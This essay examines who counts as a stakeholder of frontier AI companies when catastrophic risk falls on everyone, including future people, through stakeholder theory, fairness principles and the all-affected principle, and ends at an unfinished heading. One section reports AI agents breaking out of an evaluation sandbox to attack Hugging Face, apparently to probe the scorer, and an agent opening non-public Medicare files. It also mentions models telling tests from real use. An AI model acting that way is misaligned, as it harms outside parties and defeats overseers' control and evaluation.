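# Who counts as a stakeholder when AI risk falls on everyone, including future people

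## What a stakeholder is, and why AI risk strains the idea

A stakeholder of a company is a party whose interests the company should consider when it makes decisions. The usual examples are shareholders, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and local residents. The central claim of stakeholder theory, a branch of business ethics and management research, is that managers owe consideration to all these groups, not just shareholders. Its supporters have never agreed on who belongs on the list. The hard cases they discuss tend to be activists, governments and the press, which a company can at least identify and contact.

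Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, raise a harder case. Some researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. At worst, it would affect everyone alive and everyone who might have lived afterwards. If being affected is enough to make someone a stakeholder, each company has about eight billion stakeholders and an unknown number of future ones, and it is not obvious how a manager could use such a list.

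### From a planning memo to a theory of the company

The word "stakeholder" came out of corporate planning. *Spanning the Gap* (Slinger, 1998) traces it to Marion Doscher, a staff writer who used it in discussions at the Stanford Research Institute, a Californian think-tank. The institute applied the idea in a planning report that it sent to business subscribers in 1963. An internal memorandum from the same year defined stakeholders as "those groups without whose support the organization would cease to exist" (quoted in *The Stakeholder Concept and Strategic Management*, Freeman, 2010). The original list was shareowners, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and society.

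On that wording, a group's place depends on what the firm needs from it, not on what the firm does to it. The first list of stakeholders also included society at large, but two of the theory's founders set it aside because managers could not plan around it. In *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, Freeman and Reed (1983) objected that entries as general as "society" yield an analysis fit only for the background of a plan, and they told managers to look for specific interest groups with known aims.

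R. Edward Freeman, who teaches at the University of Virginia, gave the theory its familiar form in his 1984 book *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*. He defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of an organisation's objectives. This was much broader than the institute's definition, and later writers proposed narrower ones. His purpose was practical. By the late 1970s managers faced consumer advocates, environmental campaigns, foreign competitors and new regulators, and Freeman and Reed wanted a theory of strategy that covered hostile groups as well as friendly ones. In an interview with the university's Darden School of Business, Freeman recalled that his aim for the book was modest. He thought companies did better when they were not run only for shareholders.

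The view he opposed is older, and its best-known defence is a 1970 article by the economist Milton Friedman. Smart reconstructs Friedman's argument in *Animals as Stakeholders*. Shareholders own the corporation, and managers are their agents, so managers must serve shareholders' interests. The interest all shareholders have in common is a return on their investment, so managers must pursue profit, within the law and by honest dealing. Smart replies that shareholders own shares, which carry dividends and votes, but do not own the firm the way a couple owns its corner shop. Managers do have fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to look after the interests in their care, but these are weaker than an agent's duties and leave room for the kind of social concern that Friedman rejected. If Smart is right, a shareholding is one kind of stake among several.

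Slinger collects several versions of another objection, which doesn't depend on Friedman being right about ownership. Igor Ansoff, a writer on corporate strategy, refused in 1965 to derive a firm's objectives from the conflicting aims of the groups around it. Elaine Sternberg argued in 1994 that stakeholder theory gives no guidance on ranking competing interests, and therefore no standard for judging a business. Al Dunlap, then head of Scott Paper, objected more bluntly that stakeholders, unlike shareholders, don't pay a penny for their stake.

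Smart concedes much of this. Stakeholder theory contains no decision procedure, so a manager who uses it has to add a balancing principle from elsewhere. Smart counts this gap as an advantage because managers can fill it with ethical commitments they already accept. That is tolerable when a manager is balancing six groups, but Sternberg's complaint becomes much harder to dismiss when the list includes the whole human race and the balance is left to each manager's own convictions.

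### Three questions that need different evidence

Much of the confusion in the field came from writers who used one word for several claims. In *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation*, Donaldson and Preston (1995) distinguished three kinds. A descriptive claim is about which groups managers do consider, an instrumental claim is about which groups it pays to consider, and a normative claim is about which groups managers ought to consider, whether or not it pays. Donaldson and Preston argued that each kind needs its own evidence and argument, and they took the normative claim to be the core of the theory. *Triadic Stakeholder Theory Revisited* argues that their three theses are not cleanly descriptive, instrumental and normative, and that their normative thesis has little moral substance. The paper grants that one can construct theses of each kind, so its objection is to Donaldson and Preston's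 theses rather than to the three categories.

The distinction matters for future people, meaning people not yet born, because their standing changes sharply from one question to the next. If a survey found that no manager ever thinks about them, managers might still owe them something. A study finding that firms that treat their staff well earn more would give no reason to consider people who will never work for the firm, buy from it or sue it.

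The instrumental case for counting future people as stakeholders is weak. Freeman and Reed advised companies to allocate resources according to the importance of the turbulence that stakeholders' claims create, and people who do not yet exist create none. Jones, Felps and Bigley argue in *Ethical Theory and Stakeholder-Related Decisions* that a self-interested firm responds to stakeholders who have power over it, but that a firm may need some regard for others to respond to a claim that is merely legitimate. Future people could still matter to a self-interested firm if some living group with power, such as its engineers or a government, took up their cause. Without such a group, the only argument for counting them is moral.

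### What catastrophic AI risk is, and who doubts it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to society-wide harm, up to the death of most or all people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest official survey of the evidence. Over 100 experts gave guidance on it, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses.

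These categories include two routes to catastrophe. People could use AI to attack others, above all with biological weapons, or humans could lose control of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a system would have to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut it down for this to happen.

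The evidence on weapons is more concrete. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Company statements have since grown starker. In the system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he agreed. Companies have some interest in describing their products as powerful, so these statements alone prove little about the risk, but the companies that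 made them cannot claim to be unaware of it.

The evidence on loss of control is thinner, and experts disagree more about it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They drew on work published before December 2025, so "current" means last year's systems. They also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could leave a dangerous capability undetected. The evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its account of their survey that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously.

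Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, is among the best-known sceptics. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he regards large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, as "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the systems now on sale will not develop into machines that can outwit their makers. His argument applies less to the risk of AI helping someone build a weapon, because a system need only be good enough to get a malicious person past a particular obstacle. Companies face the question of stakeholders even while the dispute is unsettled. A manager who puts the chance of catastrophe at practically zero can ignore the question, but one who puts it at one in a hundred is deciding on behalf of a very large number of strangers.

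### Outsiders already within reach

Two events in 2026 showed that AI development affects people outside the company doing it. In June, an OpenAI agent, a system that acts on a computer with little human supervision, opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, described the July attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

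Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's test, but it bore some of the harm anyway. Neither case was a catastrophe, and the July attack does not meet the definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI identified the responsible agents and moved to contain them.

Both affected parties were also well placed to respond. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and made it public before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, and a national health scheme has a government's backing. Most people whom a catastrophe could harm have neither advantage.

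### How this differs from a factory and its neighbours

The stock example of harm to outsiders in business ethics is a factory that pollutes a river. The people downstream are limited in number and live in a known place, and some of them probably work at the factory. They can complain to the manager, petition the council or go to court, and if they win, the factory still exists and can compensate them. Catastrophic AI risk differs from this case in three ways.

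Everyone is exposed to AI risk. Smart's example of a group with plainly no stake in a company is an isolated people in the Amazon, whom Uber's expansion across American cities would neither help nor harm. But a frontier AI company could affect even them, through a pandemic from an engineered pathogen. Smart also notes that any company that emits carbon has some effect on every living thing, and infers that a bare causal connection is too permissive a criterion, since not every creature can have the relationship to the firm that a shareholder has. That inference is harder to accept for AI. One firm's carbon does very little to any one person, so it seems safe to leave that person off the list of stakeholders. An AI catastrophe might kill the same person, and although the probability may be small, nobody knows what it is.

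Most of the people exposed to AI risk have no dealings with the company creating it. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million a week or more across all companies. They think adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most of those who bear the risk therefore can't put pressure on a company as a customer or supplier ordinarily would, such as by cancelling a subscription or invoking a contract.

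Some of those affected are not yet born. Freeman and Reed drew a grid for managers that sorts stakeholders by the kind of stake they hold and the kind of power they have: votes, economic weight or political influence. The factory's neighbours at least have political influence. Someone who would be born in 2090 has an enormous stake in whether a catastrophe happens before then, but none of these kinds of power. Nobody can ask them what risks they would accept. If the worst happened, they would never exist and no one could bring a claim, so the threat of damages, which keeps many factories careful, would have no effect.

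### How to tell real weight from token weight

To say that a company should consider all these people is cheap. An interest has real weight in a company's decisions only if it can change a decision against the firm's other interests. It has token weight if managers acknowledge it, or write it down, and it cannot change anything. Four questions help to tell which is which:

- Does the interest enter the decision at all?
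- Can it change the outcome at a cost to the firm?
- Can anyone enforce it?
- Is there a case in which it did change the outcome?

A company can answer yes to the first two questions in a press release, which is why the others are included. Enforcement matters because managers leave and attitudes change. A past case matters because a rule that has never required anyone to give something up may have no force in practice, although a new rule may not have been needed yet.

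Smart illustrates the questions with SC Johnson's decision in 2004 to remove a chemical called PVDC from Saran Wrap, a food film with 18% of its market. The safety concerns centred on a related compound that was more dangerous than PVDC and more likely to be banned. PVDC made the film better than its rivals in the microwave and at keeping smells in, and the company spent a year looking for a substitute without success. Saran Wrap lost over a third of its market share. The customers' interest in their health changed the company's decision at a real cost, though no regulator had required the change. But SC Johnson is a family-owned firm with no outside shareholders to object, and the beneficiaries were people who bought its products.

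The safeguards that AI developers added to their models in 2025 are a less clear case. The people whom an engineered epidemic would kill are mostly not customers, but developers did consider their interest when they tested whether the models could help with biological weapons. Developers changed the models as a result, but still released them. They also have selfish reasons to avoid a part in a massacre, so it is hard to say how far the safeguards went against their other interests. As for enforcement, Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a small number of jurisdictions starting to turn some of it into law.

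## Broad and narrow definitions of a stakeholder

A company can weigh an interest only if it has noticed whose interest it is, so its definition of a stakeholder partly determines whose interests it considers. Most of the well-known definitions date from the 1960s to the 1990s and were written for ordinary business problems, not global catastrophe.

### What each definition was for

In their 1963 memo, planners at the Stanford Research Institute counted a group as a stakeholder if the firm needed its support to survive, because they wanted information about the groups whose support a plan would need. Freeman (1984), in *Strategic Management*, describes how the institute developed measures of each group's satisfaction so that executives could adjust a strategy before they lost support. He doubted that the memo listed the right groups even by its own test. A firm without debts does not need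 lenders, and he asked whether a privately owned maker of specialty steel needs "society" to survive. A public utility needs the government, which the memo did not list.

In 1968 the Swedish organisation theorist Eric Rhenman defined stakeholders as the people who depend on a company for their personal goals and on whom the company depends. The "and" excludes anyone who depends on a firm that doesn't need them, which for a frontier AI company is most of humanity. Freeman noticed the importance of this word, and wrote that replacing it with "or" would give a definition close to his own.

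In 1983, Freeman and Reed offered managers a narrow and a wide definition of a stakeholder. The narrow one kept the earlier test of whether an organization depends on a group for its survival, but applied it to specific groups, such as key government agencies and certain suppliers. The wide one, an early version of Freeman's familiar definition, covered any "identifiable" group or individual that can affect or is affected by the achievement of the organization's objectives, including competitors and protest groups. Freeman and Reed preferred the wide definition for planning, although many executives disliked having adversaries on the list.

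In his book a year later, Freeman kept the wide definition and dropped the word "identifiable". He included people whom a firm merely affects because groups that had no influence over firms 20 years earlier had since gained some, largely because firms had ignored how their actions affected those groups. Recognizing such groups as stakeholders early helped managers anticipate trouble. This reasoning concerns who may gain power and implies nothing about what the firm owes anyone. Freeman explicitly set aside whether all stakeholders have an equally legitimate claim on a company's resources. By his test, even terrorists count if they can disrupt the business, and in practice managers may ignore groups that currently have little or no impact on the company. Unborn people fit the wording of this definition much better than the reasoning behind it, which depends on a group's potential to influence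 the firm.

Around 1990 several writers narrowed the definition. Economists had come to describe the firm as a web of contracts, and in 1990 William Evan and Freeman himself described stakeholders as the holders of those contracts. Two years later Charles Hill and Thomas Jones required an exchange, in which a party supplies the firm with something it needs and expects something back. These definitions give a manager a finite list of stakeholders, who count because they and the firm agreed to deal with each other, but they leave out bystanders.

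In 1994, Max Clarkson, a business scholar at the University of Toronto, defined stakeholders by the risk they bear instead of by contract. Voluntary stakeholders bear a risk because they have invested something of value in the firm, such as money or years of work. Involuntary stakeholders bear a risk because the firm's activities expose them to it. Anyone who bears no risk has no stake, so a household next to a chemical plant is a stakeholder, but a newspaper that can embarrass the company is not.

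Langtry (1994), in *Stakeholders and the Moral Responsibilities of Business*, wanted a definition that could support moral conclusions. He was responding to Evan and Freeman's theory that managers have a fiduciary duty to run the firm for the benefit of its stakeholders. Because that duty is so strong, it matters who can claim it. Evan and Freeman described stakeholders as people who benefit from or are harmed by corporate actions, and whose rights those actions respect or violate. Langtry thought this flawed and instead counted the people for whose well-being the firm is significantly responsible, as well as those who hold a moral or legal claim on it.

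### Why no definition has won

When Freeman and Reed looked up "stakeholder", they found that Webster's defined it as the person who holds the stakes in a gamble and that the Oxford English Dictionary had no entry. Ordinary usage therefore could not settle how broadly to define the term.

The management scholar Samantha Miles measured how far academic definitions of a stakeholder had since diverged. She gathered 885 definitions through a bounded systematic review, a methodical search of a limited set of literature. They contained 593 different interpretations, which she sorted into 16 categories.

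Miles had already argued that more definitions would not help, because she considers "stakeholder" an essentially contested concept. The philosopher W. B. Gallie coined that term in 1956 for concepts such as art and democracy, whose proper use people keep disputing even though each side has good reasons. Gallie set out seven criteria, and Miles tested the stakeholder concept against them. If she is right, there is no universal definition to find, and researchers should argue openly about where the boundary falls. McGrath and Whitty, who write about project management, took up her conclusion but still tried to resolve the dispute by defining the term, hoping to spare later researchers the effort.

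The count of 593 definitions does not show which view is right, because so many definitions could come from carelessness as easily as from deep disagreement. Authors often reword a definition to suit the paper they are writing. Miles's case rests on the comparison with Gallie's criteria. The history above also gives her some support, because the definitions serve different purposes. A planner who wants warning of a boycott and a philosopher who wants to know whom a firm may not harm have no reason to end up with the same list of stakeholders.

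### Five people and five definitions

Suppose a frontier AI company is developing a model that carries a small risk of catastrophe. The table applies five of the definitions to an investor in the company, a user who pays for its chatbot, a farmer who never uses AI, a child born in 2080, and a person who would never be born if the catastrophe occurred.

| Who counts | Investor | Paying user | Farmer | Child born in 2080 | Person never born |
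|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 memo: groups the firm needs in order to survive | In | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Contract definitions: parties to a contract or exchange | In | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Clarkson: anyone who bears a risk, willingly or not | In | In | In | In, if a risk can fall on someone not yet alive | Disputed |
| Responsibility or claim: the firm is significantly responsible for their well-being, or they have a claim on it | In | In | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
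| Broad definition: anyone who can affect the firm's objectives or is affected by their achievement | In | In | In | In, if later effects count | Disputed |

The investor and the user count as stakeholders under every definition, though under the memo's they count only as members of a group, because losing one subscriber does not put a company out of business.

Whether the farmer is a stakeholder under Langtry's definition depends on what "significantly responsible" means. Suppose a terrorist uses the model to make a pathogen. The terrorist caused the resulting deaths, but so, in a sense, did the company, and perhaps a regulator that allowed the model's release. Langtry's notes draw on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who asked why people blame the death of flowers on the gardener who forgot to water them, when any passer-by could have watered them. They answered that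 the gardener's failure departs from what is normal, and that custom determines what is normal. The AI industry is too young to have many customs about precautions. The farmer might qualify more easily under the other half of the definition, if everyone has a moral claim against exposure to grave danger. But that conclusion would come from a moral theory rather than from the definition itself.

Whether the child of 2080 is a stakeholder depends on small differences in wording. The broad 1984 definition includes her if it covers effects that arrive decades later. The 1983 version covers only identifiable groups or individuals, and nobody can identify her now. The person who would never be born is a stakeholder only if failing to exist counts as something that happens to a person, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

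The definitions in the table that give a manager a usable list leave out most of the people a catastrophe would endanger. A contract test, for example, includes only roughly the tenth of humanity that uses the leading AI systems, and it separates people who face the same risk. A woman who once accepted a free chatbot's terms of service has a contract with the company and her sister who never tried it does not, yet an engineered pandemic would threaten them equally. But any definition that includes the sister because she is exposed must also include everyone else.

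### Whether a stake that everyone holds means anything

Robert Phillips, whose theory bases a firm's obligations on fairness, objects that the term "stakeholder" is empty if it covers everyone, because a manager would then learn nothing about a person from knowing that they are one.

When AI risk falls on everyone, the word "stakeholder" can no longer separate insiders from outsiders. But a stakeholder map has always recorded more than who is a stakeholder. In Freeman's example of a large firm, XYZ, one group of customers bought a great deal of its product, while another bought very little but needed it and had no substitute. Both groups were stakeholders, and the map was useful because it also recorded what each stood to lose.

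Freeman added that stakes change with the issue, which makes it much less strange to count everyone as a stakeholder. The price of a subscription mainly concerns subscribers, and the site of a new data centre mainly concerns the people who will live near it. The whole human race has a stake only in the few decisions that affect the risk of catastrophe, such as whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon. "Everyone" is an accurate answer when a manager asks who has something to lose from that release, although it doesn't help her if she is asking who the company's stakeholders are in general.

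People exposed to the same catastrophe can still have different kinds of stake in it. *Stakeholder Risk as Experienced by Non-Shareholder Stakeholders* distinguishes shareholders from other parties by the nature of their risks, their awareness of them, their ability to avoid them and their ability to secure compensation. A farmer is worse off than an investor in an AI company on all four counts. The investor chose a financial risk, can read about it in the company's reports, can sell her shares and hopes for a return. The farmer may never have heard of the company, cannot escape the danger and gets nothing from the company for bearing it.

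Voluntary stakeholders, such as investors, and involuntary ones differ much less in the size of their stakes. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the investor too, and her financial loss would hardly matter by comparison. She also did not choose this risk in the same way she chose to buy shares, because selling them would not remove it. Clarkson's distinction between voluntary and involuntary therefore works better for sorting risks than for sorting people. Freeman and Reed had already noted that one person can hold several stakes, such as an employee who also owns shares and buys the product.

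There is a separate dispute about how much it matters that a risk is involuntary. In *The problem of imposing risk and the procedural dimension of stakeholder management*, Cohen discusses a teaching case in which a fictional company, Caprica Energy, must choose between three drilling sites. The published exercise asks students to balance profit against possible harm to people living nearby. Cohen argues that only those people's consent could give the company the right to impose the risk on them. Caprica could at least hold a meeting near each site, but an AI company cannot ask eight billion people, and if it needed all of them to agree, any one person could stop it. Some institution would have to consent on everyone's behalf, and people not yet born could not help choose it.

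Langtry questions whether anyone needs the stakeholder vocabulary at all, a more basic doubt than Phillips's. He contrasts stakeholder theory with "tinged" stockholder theory, in which managers run the firm for its stockholders but within moral limits, and he finds that stakeholder theorists have not argued adequately for going further. Such managers would keep a product that would plainly kill people off the market because killing strangers is wrong, without having to ask whether the farmer was a stakeholder. That seems enough for flagrant cases. It helps less with a model that could lead to better medicines but carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. A limit on harming strangers would either forbid the release outright or permit it without further thought, when the manager needs to know how much the strangers' risk counts against the gain.

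The broad definition is therefore not empty. It picks out the people who are exposed to the risk, most of whom the contract definitions miss, and their stakes differ in ways that a manager could use to rank them. But it doesn't determine how much an unchosen or uncompensated risk should count, so that principle has to come from somewhere else. Freeman's practical advice would make this problem worse. A manager who follows it will give the farmer and the child only token weight, putting them on the map but then ignoring them because neither has any impact on the company today.

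### The same problem in deciding who should vote

Democratic theorists face the same difficulty when they ask who should have a vote. A community cannot settle this by voting, since it would first need to know whose votes to count. One answer is the all-affected principle, under which anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) attributes much of the principle's appeal to its simplicity. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces it to a basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control. Warren also notes that the principle often conflicts with the standard view that membership of a state determines who belongs in a democracy.

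In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin (2007) points out a circularity in letting only those whom a decision actually affects vote on it. Nobody can draw up the list of voters until the outcome is known, and the outcome depends on who is on the list. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. For a body that can set its own agenda, that means practically everybody.

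Freeman's phrase "is affected by" has the same ambiguity. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a person's interests must be actually, probably or only possibly affected. If the effect must be actual, the farmer becomes a stakeholder only when the catastrophe happens, which is too late to consider him. If it must be probable, he is not a stakeholder when the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. If a possible effect is enough, he is a stakeholder, but so is anyone whom any firm might harm in a freak accident. Clarkson's wording works better on timing, because a person can be at risk today from something that never happens. It still needs a threshold, because otherwise even a tiny risk, such as a pedestrian's risk of being hit by a company's van, would make someone a stakeholder.

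Angell and Huseby argue that a person's vote on a decision should be weighted by how much the decision affects her interests. This resembles the reply to Phillips, since it includes everyone but treats them unequally. The farmer's vote would count for almost nothing in a decision about the price of a subscription. If the decision were about a release that might kill everyone, all living people's votes would have roughly equal weight, and the investor's shares would give her little extra influence.

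The principle's implications for future people are less clear. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, apart from those already covered by our normal concern for close descendants. On this view, the principle is not at fault for giving such people no vote. The child of 2080 may fall within his exception, because people alive now could be her grandparents, but someone born in 2380 would not.

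Companies can take account of unborn people more easily than electorates can, because a manager can consider the interests of people who cannot vote or speak for themselves. Freeman and Reed did not recommend that firms always invite stakeholders to take part in decisions, because they had defined the group so broadly. But voters can remove a government, while the farmer stays on a company's list of stakeholders only as long as its managers choose to keep him there. Goodin's alternatives to giving everyone a vote include limiting what a community may decide when outsiders will bear the effects, and making it compensate them. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so if votes cannot protect the farmer either, Goodin's remaining option is to limit the decisions that a company may make alone.

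## Stakeholder claims based on fairness

Robert Phillips complained that "stakeholder" means nothing if it covers everyone. He wanted a moral reason why a firm owes something to particular groups, one that would also determine which groups count. *Stakeholder Theory and A Principle of Fairness* (1997) draws on a principle from political philosophy that people who benefit from a joint effort owe something to those who make it work. Most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill take no part in any joint effort with an AI company, so his theory is a hard test for the claim that they are stakeholders.

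### From obeying the law to running a company

Philosophers developed this idea, the principle of fair play, to explain why citizens should obey the law even if they never promised to. *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) credits H. L. A. Hart with the first concise statement of it, in 1955. Hart held that people who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from anyone who has benefited from theirs.

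In 1964 the American philosopher John Rawls set out fuller conditions. The scheme must be just and benefit its members, it must need nearly everyone's cooperation, and cooperating must require some sacrifice from each person. It must also be possible to free-ride, or enjoy the benefits without helping to produce them. Anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme then has a duty to do their part. Simmons thought some of these conditions unnecessary. He imagined a community that bans evening lawn-watering to preserve water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members broke the rule. A member who waters his lawn anyway does no damage, but he still takes advantage of neighbours who let their grass go dry.

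Robert Nozick objected that the principle of fairness would let other people put us in their debt by doing us favours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts his example, in which neighbours set up a public entertainment system and assign every adult a day to run it. Under the principle, a resident who has heard and enjoyed some of the programmes would owe a day's work, which Nozick thought plainly wrong. One can answer the objection by distinguishing between receiving a benefit and accepting it. Simmons describes a man whom a mad doctor kidnaps and injects with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer. The man benefits without accepting anything. To accept a benefit, Simmons suggests, a person must have wanted it, made some effort to get it, or at least not tried to avoid it.

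Phillips applied the principle to organisations and kept the requirement of acceptance. In his version, obligations arise when people or groups voluntarily accept the benefits of a mutually beneficial scheme that requires sacrifice or contribution from participants and in which free-riding is possible. They must then cooperate in proportion to the benefits they accept.

An engineer who works late for months to finish a model is cooperating with her company, and both expect to gain. The company willingly accepts her sacrifice and could free-ride by keeping the gains and giving her little, so it owes her a fair return. The more it has gained from her work, the more it owes. This obligation belongs to the company, not just to her manager. *Some Key Questions About Stakeholder Theory* (Phillips, 2004) argues that an organisation that can bear legal obligations can also bear moral ones.

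Phillips's principle identifies who owes something to whom, but not what they owe. In *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics* (2003), Phillips leaves that to the norms of each organisation, and he thinks everyone bound by those norms should test them through discussion. He advises managers to give groups that contribute more a larger say in decisions and a larger share of the value the firm creates, although he admits that there is no easy way to compare an investor's money with an employee's expertise.

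### Three kinds of standing

The principle sorts everyone into three classes. Normative stakeholders are groups to whom the firm owes fairness because it has accepted their contributions. Phillips lists financiers, employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. Derivative stakeholders are groups that managers should pay attention to because they can help or harm the firm. Everyone else is a non-stakeholder, a category that Phillips considers vital.

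Competitors are derivative stakeholders. Managers must watch them but have no obligation to look after their well-being. *Stakeholder Legitimacy* (2003) explains that power gives a group a legitimate claim on managers' attention because a group that can damage the firm can also damage the people to whom the firm has obligations. A manager who answers a hostile campaign is protecting her employees and investors, and has no obligation to respond for the campaigners' own sake.

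Phillips denies normative standing to activists and the natural environment. He argues that the firm has accepted no benefits from them and that they have not voluntarily contributed to its work. The claim about benefits is hard to accept for nature, since a paper mill benefits from its river and takes steps to do so. His argument about nature therefore depends on the lack of a voluntary contribution, which he can claim because a river cannot choose to cooperate with a mill.

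In *The Environment as a Stakeholder?*, Phillips and Reichart criticise an earlier attempt to make nature a stakeholder under a broad definition, but argue that a firm can still take account of nature through its legitimate stakeholders. If the people living near a mill care about the river, the firm that runs the mill has a reason to consider the river too. Phillips treats activists who share such a concern as "stakeholder proxies", although nobody has appointed them to speak for anyone.

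His boundary has not settled who counts as a stakeholder. Phillips, Barney and colleagues concede in *Stakeholder Theory* that no attempt to define the theory's limits, including Phillips's 2003 book, has won universal acceptance.

### Where this leaves the public

A farmer who never uses AI has not invested in an AI company, worked for it or bought anything from it. The company's model might cause a catastrophe that kills him, but on Phillips's theory, bearing that risk does not make him a normative stakeholder. He is a non-stakeholder for most purposes, and becomes a derivative stakeholder only if he, or someone acting for him, can affect the company.

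The company saves money and time by releasing a model before making it as safe as it could, and the farmer bears part of the resulting danger. That doesn't make him a contributor, because he never agreed to bear the danger and may not know it exists. If an imposed danger counted as a contribution, every victim of pollution would be the polluter's partner, and Phillips's theory would fail in its purpose of separating stakeholders from everyone else.

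The company's own engineers could help the farmer. They are normative stakeholders, so if they care about the safety of strangers, the company owes that concern some attention. An advocacy group could also help him if it can damage the company's reputation or win over a government. Such derivative standing can give an interest real weight, since enough pressure may force a company to drop a profitable plan. But managers have to deal only with the pressure, not the danger to the farmer, so they can either make the model safer or defeat the campaign with better publicity. If the engineers leave or the campaigners run out of money, the farmer becomes a non-stakeholder again, even though his risk of dying hasn't changed.

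### The people whose writing trained the models

Phillips developed his theory long before chatbots, but under it much of the public may count as stakeholders in them after all. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, and many of the people who wrote it have no other connection with the company. If a firm owes something to those whose contributions it accepts, it may owe something to these writers.

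The companies accepted the benefit, unlike the kidnapped man and Nozick's neighbour, who were given benefits they had not sought. The companies wanted the text and made an effort to collect it, which is more than Simmons requires.

It is harder to say whether the writers contributed voluntarily. A woman who posted recipes on a public website in 2009 chose to write them and let strangers read them, but she didn't choose to help build a language model. A programmer who released code for anyone to use for any purpose is closer to a voluntary contributor, and a novelist whose publisher never gave permission is further from one. *If Fairness is the Problem, Is Consent the Solution?* (Van Buren, 2001) proposes combining Phillips's principle with a requirement of consent drawn from social contract theory. If consent is read strictly, most of these writers would not qualify as stakeholders on this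 basis.

Phillips's 1997 principle requires the party that takes the benefit to act voluntarily and the participants to contribute or sacrifice something, without adding that they must do so willingly. On that wording, the recipe writer has a good claim. But when Phillips excludes nature and activists in 2003, he counts the lack of a voluntary contribution against them, and the same reasoning would count against her.

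A strict requirement of willingness would awkwardly make writers stakeholders in a company that asked permission to use their work, while a company that copied it without asking would owe them nothing under the principle. Phillips could answer that anyone who takes things without permission already owes compensation under ordinary morality. That seems right, but compensation for a wrong would not give the writers a say in how the company is run.

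The principle also applies only to schemes that are mutually beneficial. If the recipe writer gets a useful chatbot in exchange for her text, she and the company arguably have such a scheme. But if she gets nothing, or if the danger to her outweighs any benefit, the principle creates no obligations, however badly the company has treated her. A more plausible scheme is the one in which people keep up a shared stock of knowledge by posting recipes, answering questions on forums and writing encyclopedia articles, each giving a little and drawing on what others give. A company that takes the whole stock and adds nothing to it looks like an ordinary free-rider. This version is closer to what Hart and Rawls had in mind, but it only gives the company a duty to do its part in sharing knowledge, and a duty to prevent a pandemic would need further argument.

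If the company does owe the writers something, it would probably prefer to pay them and keep control of its decisions about safety. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, examines when someone who has benefited from others' efforts may choose what to give back. Writing about political obligation, he describes a runner whose neighbours clean the local walkways every Saturday. The runner refuses to join in but bakes them cakes each week, which they enjoy, and Klosko sees nothing obviously wrong with that. By analogy, an AI company could meet its obligation to the writers with money.

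Klosko is less comfortable with the case of Dolores, whose neighbours take turns driving the children to school. She dislikes driving, so she writes a poem in their honour instead. Some neighbours may not consider the poem a fair return, and psychologists have found that people tend to judge their own contributions generously. A company that offered writers free use of its chatbot and treated that as settling the matter would be in a similar position. But the writers can't simply dictate what the company gives in return, either. Klosko thinks it unfair for neighbours who have trimmed a street's trees to order another resident to paint the firehouse without consulting her, even if the work is about equal.

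Phillips would have the company and the writers discuss the matter, and the writers could ask for safety instead of money. Klosko suggests that a demand is fair only if the burden it imposes is no greater than the benefit received. One person's recipes add almost nothing to a model, so she could not reasonably demand that the company abandon a release. But the model could not exist without what all the writers together supplied, and their joint claim might be large enough to cover expensive precautions. They would need some way of acting together to press that claim. Klosko recommends democratic procedures for disputes on the scale of a country, but writers scattered across the world have no common legislature.

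Even if this argument succeeds, it gives people standing for the wrong reason. Someone who has posted on forums every day for 20 years would have more say than someone who posted once, although both would die in the same catastrophe. The farmer may have written nothing that a company could use, and a child who will be born in 2080 has written nothing at all. The argument better supports paying writers than protecting everyone the technology endangers.

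### What a company owes to non-stakeholders

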